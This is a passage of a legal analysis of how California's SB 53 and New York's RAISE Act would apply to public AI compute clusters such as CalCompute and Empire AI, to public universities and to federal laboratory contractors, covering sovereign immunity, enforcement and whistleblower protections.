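The vetoed SB 1047 dealt with hosts directly. A person operating a large computing cluster would have needed written procedures for any customer who used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The operator would have had to:

- record who the customer was and the business purpose of the work;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
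- keep records and give them to the Attorney General on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

The rules applied only to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, about that of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. No public machine now running in the United States appears to reach that level at 16-bit speeds. The rules could have covered a private nonprofit's cluster, but not a public university's.

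AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) summarizes that bill's plan for CalCompute. SB 53 kept the plan but dropped SB 1047's rules for operators, so the state could build a very large computer whose operator would have no legal duty to find out whether someone was training a frontier model on it.

If thieves took a model's weights from the cluster and someone died as a result, the host might discover the theft before the developer did. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the host has no duty to report it. The host could still report it, because the state must also accept reports from the public.

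A cluster's operator can close much of this gap through its terms of use. It could ask applicants how much computing power they plan to use and require them to report stolen weights. A large developer would also have reason to ask about the cluster's security, because its frontier AI framework must cover how it protects unreleased weights.

### How SB 53 would set up CalCompute

SB 53 does not itself create a computer. It asks a consortium within California's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) to design one, and the text in AGORA divides the consortium's 14 seats as follows:

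| Members | Seats | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| UC, other public and private academic research institutions, and national laboratories | 4 | Secretary of Government Operations |
| Experts in technology and AI | 4 | Secretary of Government Operations |
| Labor organizations whose workers are affected | 3 | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Ethicists, consumer advocates and other public interest groups | 3 | Senate Rules Committee |

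The governor's administration would therefore choose eight of the 14 members. UC, Stanford and a national laboratory could all have seats, but helping to design the cluster would not make any of them the developer of a model that someone later trained on it.

The consortium must make "reasonable efforts" to place CalCompute within UC "to the extent possible," so it could recommend placing it elsewhere if UC declined or the arrangement proved impractical. The act requires a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" with staff to run it and support its users, but does not specify who must own it.

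The consortium must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. It must estimate the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and recommend who should govern it and how to choose its users and projects. Screening rules like those in SB 1047 would fit most naturally in the recommendations on users and projects. The consortium dissolves once it submits the report, so it could not train models itself or manage the finished cluster.

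Under its final subdivision, the CalCompute section takes effect only once the legislature provides money for it, whether in the budget or in a separate bill. Until then, the official consortium, the preference for UC and the reporting deadline have no legal force. The rest of SB 53, including the duties on developers, does not depend on this funding.

### Has California funded it?

California does not appear to have funded CalCompute. In April 2026 the UC Academic Senate committee on computing noted that a couple of campuses were already involved but the legislature had not yet appropriated any money. UC's technology officers were also considering two alternatives, a regional consortium with federal funding and a system led by UC.

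The state then left CalCompute out of its budget during a review in May, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). The final budget agreement in June does not seem to have reversed that decision. The education summary in the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) lists 5% increases in operating funds for UC and CSU, but nothing for CalCompute.

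The budget did include $400,000 a year to build links between technology companies, research universities and national laboratories, according to the California State Budget's *General Government and Statewide Issues* (2026). But that money goes to the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development for the stated purpose of helping emerging industries grow, not designing a public cluster.

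There is also no sign that officials have appointed the 14 members. According to an undated page by the UC CalCompute Coalition, an independent group that supports the project, the consortium has not yet been appointed and appointments require an appropriation. The coalition has been collecting applications from people seeking its nomination.

The consortium that now exists is not the one SB 53 describes. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that an independent community group decided to form it on its own after the state left the project out of the budget, and that GovOps "gave us their blessing." The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities and plans to publish its report by 1 January 2027.

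The same group appears to be behind a nonprofit called CalCompute, which describes itself as "not a government agency." In a funding request, it sought $3,700 for AI tools to help write the report and $10,000 to rent computing power. It listed the future cluster's legal form and relationship with UC among its unanswered questions.

GovOps's approval may give the volunteers' work some influence, but it does not replace appointments by the Secretary, the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee. The nonprofit's legal status also does not determine the public cluster's legal status, because the legislature could accept the report and still put CalCompute inside UC or a state agency.

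GovOps now supports building the cluster. Its report of 16 November 2026 recommended a publicly owned and operated CalCompute where independent researchers could test advanced AI systems, according to StateScoop. It would be funded by a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organizations. Those organizations would assess AI models for safety under SB 813, a recently signed law mentioned in the Governor of California's announcement of the report.

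If CalCompute were used mainly for testing, its users would seldom become frontier developers. Researchers who only evaluate a company's model do not train it, so the company remains the developer. Giving researchers access to evaluate the model would not count as deploying it. Researchers could become frontier developers if they retrained the model extensively as part of a test.

### Empire AI's legal form

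New York has already built a shared computer and separated its ownership from its management. The New York State Senate's text of the Empire AI law describes the institute at the University at Buffalo as a "state-owned research and computing facility." The Empire AI consortium, a not-for-profit corporation, operates and manages it. The university may construct the facility at the consortium's direction.

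The founding members were two public university systems, SUNY and CUNY, and five private institutions: Columbia, Cornell, NYU, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the Flatiron Institute. Others have joined since. The consortium is legally separate from its members, so their status under the RAISE Act does not automatically determine its own.

The consortium is probably a "person." It is a corporation with private members, so it looks more like a nongovernmental organization than a state department does. The Empire AI law calls the facility state-owned but does not call the consortium a state agency. If New York's courts followed *Wells*, public money and a public purpose would not be enough to stop the consortium from being a "person."

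On the other hand, the consortium manages state property under a state law, and its members include public universities. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the US Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government for purposes of constitutional rights because Congress had created it by special law to serve public goals and the government had kept the power to appoint most of its directors. The case did not interpret the word "person," but a New York court might draw on it to ask who controls the consortium's board.

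The RAISE Act expressly exempts the consortium and the institute, so this question doesn't need to be settled. The exemption has little effect on the consortium's usual work, because hosting other people's training runs creates no duties anyway. It would matter if the consortium's own staff trained a frontier model.

### Does the exemption cover Empire AI's users?

A startup that trained a model at Empire AI's facility in Buffalo would probably not be exempt, because the exemption does not mention Empire AI's users. The Empire AI law does not specify whether startups may use the facility, so the question could arise only if the consortium allowed them to.

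The startup's best argument would be that the institute's exemption must add something to the law. The law already exempts the corporation that runs the institute, and the institute itself is a facility that may not be a legal person. For the institute's own exemption to have any effect, it might have to cover all training that takes place there.

This argument has a serious problem, because the RAISE Act regulates developers rather than the facilities they use. On the startup's reading, a leading AI company could avoid the law by renting time on the Buffalo machines. The legislature more likely named both bodies out of caution.

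Among Empire AI's founding members, the Flatiron Institute has the least protection. SUNY and CUNY are probably not "persons," and the private universities have the research exemption. Flatiron has neither defense for a frontier model that its own scientists trained.

If Columbia and Cornell trained a model together, the pair might count as a separate "person" with no exemption. But a court would probably be reluctant to impose duties on two exempt universities just because they worked together.

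### One model under three legal forms

CalCompute's legal form would matter if its own staff trained a model. Suppose they used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and posted the weights online. The table compares the duties under SB 53 if CalCompute is part of UC, a new nonprofit with annual revenue of $50 million, or a state agency.

| Legal form | Developer | Is the developer a "person"? | Duties if it is |
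|---|---|---|---|
| Part of UC | The Regents | Disputed, but probably not for research | All the duties of a large frontier developer |
| New nonprofit | The nonprofit | Yes | Basic duties, unless affiliates bring total revenue above $500 million |
| State agency | The agency or the state | Probably not | Probably all the duties of a large frontier developer |

If CalCompute is part of UC, it would have no separate legal identity, so the Regents would be the developer and CalCompute's own small budget would be irrelevant. If the Regents are a "person" under the act, UC's revenue makes them a large frontier developer. They would need a frontier AI framework and the fuller risk reports, and could face civil penalties. Otherwise they have no duties under the act, so the lighter duties of a small developer would not apply in either case.

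A new nonprofit would be a "person," and its own revenue would be only a tenth of the threshold for large developers. It would have to publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. It would not need a framework, and SB 53 sets no civil penalties for small developers.

The affiliate rule could change this if UC had the power to appoint most of the nonprofit's board, because UC would then probably control it. An affiliate must itself be a "person," so the result would depend on whether UC is one. If it is, its roughly $57 billion in revenue would count and the nonprofit would be large. Otherwise, UC's revenue would not add to the nonprofit's $50 million.

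Revenue from other bodies that UC controls could still count toward the nonprofit's total. The definition of "affiliate" includes a person "under common control with" the developer, and it does not require the controlling body to be a "person." If UC also controlled a separately incorporated hospital with $600 million in revenue, the hospital would be the nonprofit's affiliate. Their combined revenue of $650 million would make the nonprofit a large developer even if the law did not cover UC itself.

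If several universities shared control, their revenues would probably not count. SB 53 does not define "control," but federal securities rules define it as the power to direct an organization's management and policies. If UC, Stanford and the University of Southern California each appointed a third of the board, none of them would have that power alone. A court might look more closely if one university had a veto or always chose the director.

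The timing of the revenue test would also help a new organization. A nonprofit founded in 2028 would have no 2027 revenue of its own to count, so even a $600 million grant at its founding could not make it a large developer until 2029.

**A state agency.** The rule that general words do not normally bind the government would protect an agency at least as well as it protects UC. If the agency is not a "person," it has no duties. If it is, a court would have trouble explaining why the state that controls it is not one too. If the state is also a "person," its revenue would count, and the agency's own $50 million would hardly matter. The Assembly Budget Committee put total state spending for 2026–27 at $351.7 billion, so the state would exceed the threshold.

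Under the affiliate rule, therefore, a public body would have the heaviest duties if the law covered it, while a nonprofit doing the same work would have only light ones if no larger institution controlled it. Yet the law would certainly cover the nonprofit and probably not the public body.

All three results assume that CalCompute's staff did the training. If a Stanford team trained the model on the cluster instead, Stanford would have the duties of a large frontier developer, whichever form CalCompute took. If a small startup did, it would have only the basic duties, unless an investor with large revenues controlled it.

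In New York, only the nonprofit would clearly be covered, and it could not use Empire AI's exemption. If New York set up another cluster organized the same way, the legislature would have to add it to the list to give it the same exemption.

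## Whether a state can enforce these laws against a public university

A law can apply to a public university even if nobody can enforce it there, because sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent, sometimes protects public universities. How much this matters depends on who is suing. California's Attorney General would find it much easier to sue UC than a public university in Texas, and a UC employee's chances depend on which whistleblower law the employee sues under.

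### Could California's Attorney General fine UC?

Sovereign immunity probably would not stop California from suing UC in state court. Immunity mainly protects a state from suits by private parties, and here the state would be the one suing. The Regents are a separate corporation with their own lawyers, so the Attorney General would not have to represent both sides. A laboratory inside a state department would be harder to sue, because the state would in effect be suing itself.

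UC's better defense is section 818 of California's Government Code, which protects public bodies from punitive damages. Courts award these in addition to compensation, to punish the defendant. The section also covers any other award meant mainly to punish the defendant and make an example of it. UC could argue that a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to publish a document is a punishment because it compensates nobody.

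The California Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar argument in *Kizer v. County of San Mateo* (Panelli, 1991), holding that section 818 did not protect the county from state penalties. State officials had assessed $27,750 in penalties after concluding that violations of patient care rules at a long-term care facility run by the county led to one patient's death and endangered two others.

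Section 818 is part of a statute about compensating people for injuries, but the penalties in *Kizer* enforced health and safety standards. The state could impose them without proving malice, even if nobody had been hurt. The legislature had set the range of amounts, and the money went toward the cost of enforcement. The county argued that bad publicity, the threat of losing its license and patients' lawsuits would be enough to make it comply. Panelli replied that the patients were often too poor to go elsewhere, that revoking a license was a "draconian" remedy, and that sick people should not have to do the state's enforcement work.

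*L.A. Unified School Dist. v. Super. Ct.* (Guerrero, 2023) later overruled part of *Kizer*. A student had sued the Los Angeles school district, alleging that a school employee assaulted her after the district covered up his relationship with another student, and sought triple damages under a law on such cover-ups. The court held that section 818 barred the extra damages. It rejected language in *Kizer* suggesting that the section covers only awards that are "simply or solely" punitive, but it did not reject *Kizer*'s main holding that the section does not apply to penalties enforcing health and safety rules.

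Section 818 probably would not protect UC from SB 53's penalties, which look more like those in *Kizer* than like triple damages. They apply even if nobody is injured, and the Attorney General does not have to prove bad intent when a developer fails to publish a report. UC would have a somewhat better argument about false statements, because the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so liability for them depends partly on fault. UC could also point out that the court sets the amount according to the severity of the violation, since *Guerrero* treated discretion over the amount as one sign of a punitive award.

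A court would have to decide that UC is a "person" under SB 53 before *Kizer* became relevant. The care facility law in *Kizer* expressly required the state to hold public and private facilities to the same standards, so the county was plainly covered. SB 53 has no such provision. In *Stone*, hospital workers sought penalties under a law that lets employees sue on the state's behalf, and the court held that public employers were not covered. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *PAGA Paraphrased* attributes that result to the law's wording, history and public policy.

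A $1 million fine would matter little to UC, which takes in that much about every nine minutes. SB 53 sets its maximum fine "per violation" but does not specify how to count violations, so UC could owe more for several missed documents. The Attorney General might still care more about getting the missing report than about collecting a fine.

SB 53's enforcement section mentions only penalties, not court orders to comply. The Attorney General might seek such an order against a company under the unfair competition law, but UC is not a "person" under that law. A writ of mandate, a court order that makes a public body carry out a duty the law clearly imposes, might work better. It would suit a simple duty to publish a transparency report better than a dispute about whether UC's risk assessments were good enough.

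### Could New York penalize SUNY?

New York's case would probably fail before immunity became an issue, because SUNY is unlikely to count as a "person." The registration rules have the same problem, because the $1,000 daily penalty in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) applies to "any person" who operates a model without a current filing. SUNY could also rely on the exemption for academic research.

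Suppose a court nevertheless found that the law covered a commercial chatbot run by a SUNY campus. New York's Attorney General would enforce the law but also normally defends SUNY in court, so the same office would be responsible for both sides unless one side hired outside lawyers. SUNY might also argue that the case belonged in the Court of Claims, which hears most claims for money against the state.

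New York's nearest equivalent to section 818 is *Sharapata v. Town of Islip* (1982), in which the state's highest court held that the state and its local governments do not have to pay punitive damages. SUNY could argue that a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation has the same effect as punitive damages. The Attorney General could answer with the reasoning in *Kizer*, which New York's courts could follow but would not have to.

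The Department of Financial Services could impose the daily penalty itself after a hearing. If SUNY refused to pay, one part of the state government would be trying to collect from another. The governor oversees the department and appoints most of SUNY's trustees, so the two sides would probably settle the matter privately before a hearing.

Private universities have none of these defenses. If Columbia licensed a frontier model commercially and did not register, New York could enforce the law against it as it would against a company.

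### Can one state sue another state's university?

A state has less power over another state's university than over its own. In *Franchise Tax Board of California v. Hyatt* (2019), an inventor had sued California's tax agency in a Nevada state court, alleging that it abused him during an audit. The US Supreme Court held that a private party cannot sue a state in another state's courts unless the state being sued consents.

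*Hyatt* overruled *Nevada v. Hall* (1979). In that case, a University of Nevada employee caused a car crash in California, and the injured people won damages from Nevada in a California court. They could not win damages there today if the university counted as part of the state.

*Hyatt* is about private suits, so it does not directly settle whether California's Attorney General could sue a Texas university. But under federal law, only the US Supreme Court can hear lawsuits between states. If suing the university counted as suing Texas, a California court would have to dismiss the case whether or not *Hyatt* applied.

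California could then ask the US Supreme Court to hear the case, but the court accepts few disputes between states. Those it has heard include two over sewage that a public agency had handled at the defendant state's direction. The court would be unlikely to hear a claim for fines. In *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* (1888), it refused to help Wisconsin collect penalties from a New Orleans insurance company that had not filed a required statement with the state's insurance regulator. An SB 53 penalty for failing to publish a report would be very similar.

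The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the university is an "arm of the state," a body so closely tied to the state that it shares the state's immunity.

### What the New Jersey Transit decision changed

In *Galette v. New Jersey Transit Corporation*, decided on 4 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court gave a clearer test for whether an entity is an arm of the state. New Jersey Transit buses injured Jeffrey Colt in Manhattan in 2017 and Cedric Galette in Philadelphia a year later, and each man sued in his home state. New York's highest court held that the transit corporation was not an arm of New Jersey, while Pennsylvania's held that it was. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the New York court, so both men could continue their suits.

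Under *Galette*, courts look mainly at how the state has set up the body:

- **Legal separateness.** The best evidence is a corporation that can sue and be sued, own property, make contracts and borrow money.
- **Liability.** A body is more likely to be an arm if the law makes the state pay judgments against it. A habit of subsidizing the body, or an expectation that the state would rescue it, counts for much less.
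- **Control.** Courts may consider the state's power over the body, but cautiously, because a state ultimately controls everything it creates.

New Jersey Transit was a corporation, and state law provided that its debts were not the state's. The court did not consider it an arm of the state, even though the governor could veto its board's decisions, the state funded between 15% and 46% of its operating budget, and its work was important to the public. Justice Sotomayor noted in her opinion that the court had never found a corporation liable for its own judgments to be an arm of a state.

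Twenty-three states had asked the court to accept whatever label a state gave a body. New Jersey's law called NJ Transit an "instrumentality of the State." Sotomayor replied that the same law also called it a corporation, so a court would still have to choose between labels. A state that wants its corporation to have immunity can amend its law and take on the corporation's debts. Bloomberg Law's *NJ Transit Can Be Sued in Other States, Supreme Court Says* (2026) suggested that the decision could affect hundreds of state-created bodies that operate across state lines.

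Public universities could be among them. The opinion discusses *Hopkins v. Clemson* (1911), in which a landowner sued a South Carolina state college over an embankment that redirected a river and ruined his property. The college was a corporation that could be sued, so he could seek damages from it. But the state owned the land under the embankment, so an order to remove the embankment might have needed the state's consent.

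### A Texas university's model

The University of Texas at Austin is a realistic example, because its Horizon computer could train a frontier model in under a year. Suppose the university trains one, posts the weights online without a transparency report, and people in California and New York download them.

The RAISE Act probably does not cover a public university from any state, in which case New York could not enforce it against one. It is less clear whether California could enforce SB 53 against another state's public university. California's rule that general words in a statute do not cover the government developed mainly to protect its own public bodies, so a court might be less willing to assume that the legislature also wanted to protect those of Texas. However, it would be strange for SB 53 to cover the University of Texas but not UC.

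If the Texas university is a "person," its revenue would make it a large frontier developer, so California's Attorney General could seek penalties. A California court would then need to determine whether, under Texas law, the university is a corporation with the usual powers and whether Texas is formally liable for judgments against it.

Federal courts have usually treated Texas's state universities as arms of the state. If that is still right after *Galette*, the suit could not continue in California. If a court found that the university was legally separate and paid its own judgments, the Attorney General could sue it there, much as Colt sued New Jersey Transit in New York. Funding from the Texas legislature would make little difference.

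UC could face the same problem elsewhere. Under *Galette*, the Regents' corporate powers are strong evidence that UC is separate from the state. UC could point to its place in the state constitution and to the many earlier decisions that treated it as an arm of California. Much would depend on whether California is formally liable for judgments against UC. Even if UC lost its immunity, New York could not enforce the RAISE Act against it, because UC would still not be a "person" under the Act.

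Whether a university is an arm of the state is a separate question from whether it is a "person." *Galette* notes that Amtrak is part of the government for free speech purposes but lacks the government's immunity from lawsuits. Similarly, UC could be a public body that SB 53 does not cover and still lack immunity from an ordinary negligence suit in another state.

### A nonprofit consortium

The Empire AI consortium would have little chance of claiming New York's immunity. It is a separate corporation, like New Jersey Transit, and the state has even less control over it if its private members help run it. Public money and a public purpose would not help its claim. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated an earlier observation that the American Red Cross does not acquire a state's immunity when it does rescue work the state would otherwise do.

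This could matter in California, where Empire AI has no exemption and SB 53 could apply if the consortium's own staff trained a frontier model. Even then, the consortium would probably be too small to face penalties, because its total budget of $500 million is spread over several years of construction and equipment. That would change if one of its larger members controlled it.

Because New York owns the computing facility in Buffalo, *Clemson* suggests that a court order affecting the building or the machines might need the state's consent, even if the consortium itself had no immunity. SB 53 does not provide for such orders, but it would if the legislature added the recommended power to order an emergency shutdown.

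### Could a UC employee sue?

SB 53 gives employees who assess or manage critical safety risks a strong claim if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger. Under Labor Code section 1107.1, as AGORA reproduces it, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. A court can also order the developer to stop retaliating, and the order stays in force during an appeal.

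UC's employees can use this section only if UC is a "frontier developer," which again depends on whether it is a "person." Section 1106, elsewhere in the Labor Code, might seem to solve this problem because it defines "employee" to include people who work for the state, a city or the University of California, according to *State of California protects whistleblowers*, a page from the public employees' union SEIU 721.

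But section 1106 applies to a list of older whistleblower provisions, and SB 53 did not add section 1107.1 to that list. SB 53 put the new rules in a separate chapter with their own definition of "covered employee." Section 1106 also defines only who is an employee, so a UC researcher could be an employee and still not work for a frontier developer.

Section 1106 probably hurts the researcher's case, because the legislature had already named UC there, in a neighboring chapter, and did not do so in SB 53. In *Stone*, Corrigan cited several Labor Code provisions that expressly cover public employers as evidence that the legislature includes such employers when it wants to. Corrigan also warned against inferring too much from a statute's silence, since other provisions expressly exclude public employers.

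The researcher would still have two older laws, neither of which depends on the meaning of "frontier developer."

| Law | Does it cover UC staff? | What they can report | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (Labor Code section 1107.1) | Only if UC is a "person" | A specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Probably does not cover UC |
| Labor Code section 1102.5 | Yes | A suspected violation of law | The employee must use UC's complaint process first |
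| California Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | Waste, fraud, lawbreaking or a threat to public health | UC can decide the complaint itself |

Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports an apparent violation of the law to a government agency or a manager. This may be a poor fit for AI risk. Suppose a UC scientist finds that an unreleased model gives expert help with a biological weapon. UC may not have broken any law, and if SB 53 does not cover UC, failing to file a risk summary is not a violation either. But the scientist needs only a reasonable belief that the law was broken, and while the meaning of "person" remains unsettled, it would be hard to call a belief that SB 53 covers UC unreasonable.

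Courts hear whistleblower retaliation claims against UC. Arnold Scheer, a doctor, alleged that the university retaliated against him for raising concerns about patient safety and mismanagement. A trial court ruled for UC without a trial, but an appeals court reversed because the judge had applied the wrong standard, according to Proskauer's *Scheer v. The Regents of the Univ. of Cal* (2022). However, the California Supreme Court held in *Campbell v. Regents* (2005) that UC employees must complain internally before they sue.

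### How UC's own process can end a case

The Whistleblower Protection Act suits the scientist better because it covers threats to public health even when nobody has broken the law. Its weakness is that UC investigates complaints against itself. The California Supreme Court's decision in *Miklosy v. The Regents of the University of California* (2008) shows how much this can matter.

Leo Miklosy and Luciana Messina were computer scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which UC then ran. They worked on a project that used lasers to test the safety and reliability of nuclear weapons. They warned managers that large robotic devices might collide inside the target chamber and that the control software was untested. Supervisors fired Miklosy in February 2003. Messina resigned a week later after overhearing that she would be next.

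Both filed retaliation complaints with UC. A laboratory employee interviewed 23 witnesses and concluded that Miklosy had lost his job for poor performance and that managers had tried to persuade Messina to stay. The laboratory's director adopted the findings within the deadline. The two scientists sued for damages, but the California Supreme Court ruled against them because the act allowed a damages suit against UC only if it failed to decide the complaint in time.

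The court thought UC's constitutional autonomy gave the legislature reason to defer to it. It added that UC's process still could not be so careless or arbitrary that it violated due process, and that an employee could ask a court to review the decision by seeking a writ of mandate. That review is limited, and the scientists had not asked for it.

The legislature appears to have loosened this rule since then. The act already allowed employees of California State University (CSU) to seek a remedy if the university had not "satisfactorily" dealt with a complaint within 18 months, and a later amendment seems to have added the same words for UC. In *Runyon v. Board of Trustees of the California State University*, the California Supreme Court held that CSU employees can sue for damages without first overturning the university's decision in a separate case. If courts read the amended rule for UC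 the same way, a scientist in Miklosy's position could now get a trial.

New York's law has no whistleblower rules, so a SUNY employee would have to rely on the state's general protections for public employees.

### Pressure without a lawsuit

A state can also influence its universities through their funding. California gives UC billions of dollars a year, and the legislature controls that money despite UC's autonomy. Lawmakers could make some of it conditional on UC following SB 53's reporting rules. Cutting UC's general funding over one missing report would mostly hurt students, so a narrower condition would be more credible. For example, if the legislature funds CalCompute, it could require everyone who trains a frontier model on the cluster to publish a transparency report, whether or not they count as a "person" under SB 53.

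Legislative committees can also ask UC's leaders to explain at a public hearing what models the university is training. They would probably have to ask directly. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on safety incidents, but it will anonymize and combine the information, so the report will not show whether UC reported anything.

Journalists and other members of the public could request UC's records under the California Public Records Act. Chip rental contracts would help show how much computing power a project used, and internal emails might show whether anyone assessed its risks. UC could withhold some records under the act's exemptions, and a requester might have to go to court to get the rest. Stanford does not have to answer such requests, so outsiders might learn more about a Berkeley model than a Stanford one, even if SB 53 covered only Stanford's.

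UC could also comply voluntarily by publishing a transparency report and reporting any incidents, as any member of the public can. The Regents could go further and make SB 53's duties university policy. In *Miklosy*, the California Supreme Court, quoting an earlier decision, said the Regents' internal policies can have a status "equivalent to that of state statutes." Such a policy could bind every campus without UC conceding that SB 53 already did.

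## Federal laboratories and the limits set by federal law

Federal agencies have a stronger defense against these laws than state universities do. A state cannot regulate a federal agency unless Congress clearly consents, and Congress does not appear to have consented to state rules on frontier AI. If NASA's own staff at the Ames Research Center trained a frontier model, California could not make the agency publish a transparency report.

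Contractors are a harder case. They run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, including Lawrence Berkeley and Lawrence Livermore in California and Brookhaven on Long Island. Courts give contractors less protection than agencies but disagree about how much less.

### Why Congress has to consent

The rule, known as intergovernmental immunity, comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the US Supreme Court struck down a Maryland tax on the Bank of the United States, because a state that could tax a federal institution could also obstruct it. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the court held that a postal employee did not need a state license to drive for work.

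Congress can waive the immunity, but courts read waivers narrowly. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), Kentucky wanted federal facilities to obtain state air pollution permits. The Clean Air Act required those facilities to follow state pollution rules, yet the US Supreme Court held that they did not need permits, because Congress had not clearly required permits. The Court repeated *Hancock*'s requirement of "a clear congressional mandate" in *United States v. Washington* (2022).

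*Hancock* suggests that even a federal statute telling agencies to follow state AI safety rules might not require them to register with New York's regulator. Congress would probably have to mention registration, as it mentioned air pollution permits when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1977.

### Four cases about contractors

*Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988) concerned a worker who fell from a scaffold at a privately run federal uranium plant in Ohio. Ohio gave injured workers extra compensation if the employer had broken a state safety rule. The US Supreme Court allowed the award because a federal statute let states apply their workers' compensation laws on federal premises. The court added that, without such a statute, a federally owned facility doing federal work is protected from direct state regulation even if a contractor runs it.

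In *Boeing v. Movassaghi* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, struck down a California law on cleaning up a former rocket and nuclear research site near Los Angeles. The law set stricter standards for that site than for others and regulated how the Energy Department's contractor did its work.

*United States v. Washington* involved another contaminated site, Hanford, where the federal government once made material for nuclear weapons. Washington State had made it easier for federal contract workers there to claim compensation for illness. Duff's *Justices overturn Washington workers' compensation law* describes the law as an attempt to help people who fell ill cleaning up nuclear waste. The US Supreme Court unanimously struck it down because it placed costs on the federal government that state and private employers did not bear.

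The fourth case is the Ninth Circuit's *The GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022). California had banned private detention facilities, which the federal immigration agency used for almost all its detention in the state. The court held, by eight votes to three, that the ban probably violated the Supremacy Clause because it would have overridden the agency's choice of who did its work. But it also described a contractor's protection as "substantially narrower" than an agency's.

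Under the resulting test, a state law is invalid if it regulates the federal government directly or discriminates against the government or its contractors. In the Ninth Circuit, a law aimed at contractors can count as direct regulation if it would control federal operations, but not merely because it makes them more expensive.

### How much control is too much?

More recent Ninth Circuit rulings favor the states. In 2025, the court held that Washington's minimum wage law applied to immigration detainees in Tacoma, whom the private prison company GEO Group usually paid $1 a day for jobs such as cooking and cleaning. In *The GEO Group v. Inslee*, the court lifted a trial judge's order blocking parts of another Washington law, which provided for unannounced inspections and civil penalties at private detention facilities.

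GEO asked the US Supreme Court to review both rulings. Its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) in the inspection case argued that the Ninth Circuit had departed from at least three other federal appeals courts. According to IANS's *US top court leaves detainee pay ruling intact* (2026), the justices declined both cases on 7 December 2026 without giving reasons. The refusal sets no national precedent, but it leaves the Ninth Circuit's approach in place in California.

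Federal contractors may have more protection in New York, which is in a different circuit. In *United States v. Town of Windsor* (1985), the federal appeals court that covers New York reasoned that enforcing a local regulation against federal contractors would have the same effect as enforcing it against the government. Brookhaven's operating contractor would probably rely on that case.

### Applying the test to AI laws

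Most duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act involve disclosure, which is probably the easiest kind of rule to apply to a contractor. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the US Supreme Court considered North Dakota's rules for companies that supplied liquor to military bases. The justices disagreed about whether the state could require special labels, but all nine voted to uphold a reporting requirement.

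New York's registration rule is more vulnerable. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not require a company to get a state license before working on a federal construction project. Registration is less intrusive than a license because New York's office does not judge whether a developer is competent, but the developer would still have to file with the state before doing federal work.

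| Duty | Closest case | Likely result for a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Publish transparency reports and report incidents | *North Dakota*, on reports from liquor suppliers | Probably enforceable, unless federal law makes the information secret |
| Protect whistleblowers (California only) | The Tacoma ruling on detainees' wages | Probably enforceable |
| Write and follow a frontier AI framework | *Boeing*, on how a contractor carried out a federal cleanup | Uncertain |
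| Register before developing a model (New York only) | *Leslie Miller*, on contractors' licenses | Probably unenforceable |

The framework is hard to classify because the developer writes it. Neither state would tell a laboratory which tests to run. But the state could seek a penalty if the contractor departed from its published framework, even on the Energy Department's orders.

A contractor in that position would have a separate defense for work it did as the federal government lawfully directed. In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026), the US Supreme Court called this "a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit." A contractor that loses the argument before trial therefore cannot appeal until there is a final judgment (Manfredi, 2026, *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable*).

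The contractor's broadest argument would rely on *Goodyear*. A federal laboratory is a federally owned facility doing federal work, so the contractor could argue that even a reporting duty is direct regulation. The Ninth Circuit would probably reject that argument if the duty were only to publish a short description of a model, because that would change little about how the laboratory operates.

### Do the laws discriminate against federal laboratories?

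Neither law singles out federal contractors, but a contractor might still complain that each state treats its own institutions better. For example, New York exempts Empire AI but not Brookhaven, and in California, Livermore's contractor would have duties that UC might not have.

The US solicitor general, who represents the federal government at the Supreme Court, made a similar point in the Tacoma wage case. Washington State required wages at a federal detention facility that it did not require for people held in its own facilities. The Court declined to hear the case, so the argument remains open outside the Ninth Circuit.

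New York could answer that it treats Brookhaven's contractor like any other private developer. The outcome would depend on whether a court compared Brookhaven with OpenAI or with Empire AI. The comparison with Empire AI seems stronger if both trained models for scientific research, and New York's law gives no reason for treating them differently.

### Who trains a model at a federal laboratory?

The Energy Department owns the computers, pays for the work and sets the laboratory's mission. But the contractor employs the people who would choose the data and run the training, so it fits the term "developer" more naturally.

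The department might count as a second developer if its officials directed the training in detail. That would make little practical difference, because neither state could regulate the department. The contractor could argue that it was only the department's agent, but courts have not usually treated contractors as part of the government. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the US Supreme Court allowed New Mexico to tax companies that managed federal nuclear facilities, including the operator of Sandia, a weapons laboratory.

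The answers differ among the three laboratories because their contractors are different kinds of organization.

| Laboratory | Operating contractor | Is the contractor a "person"? | Main defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley | UC | Disputed, but probably not for research | SB 53 does not cover public universities |
| Lawrence Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security, a company whose partners include UC and the engineering firm Bechtel | Yes | Intergovernmental immunity and the terms of its federal contract |
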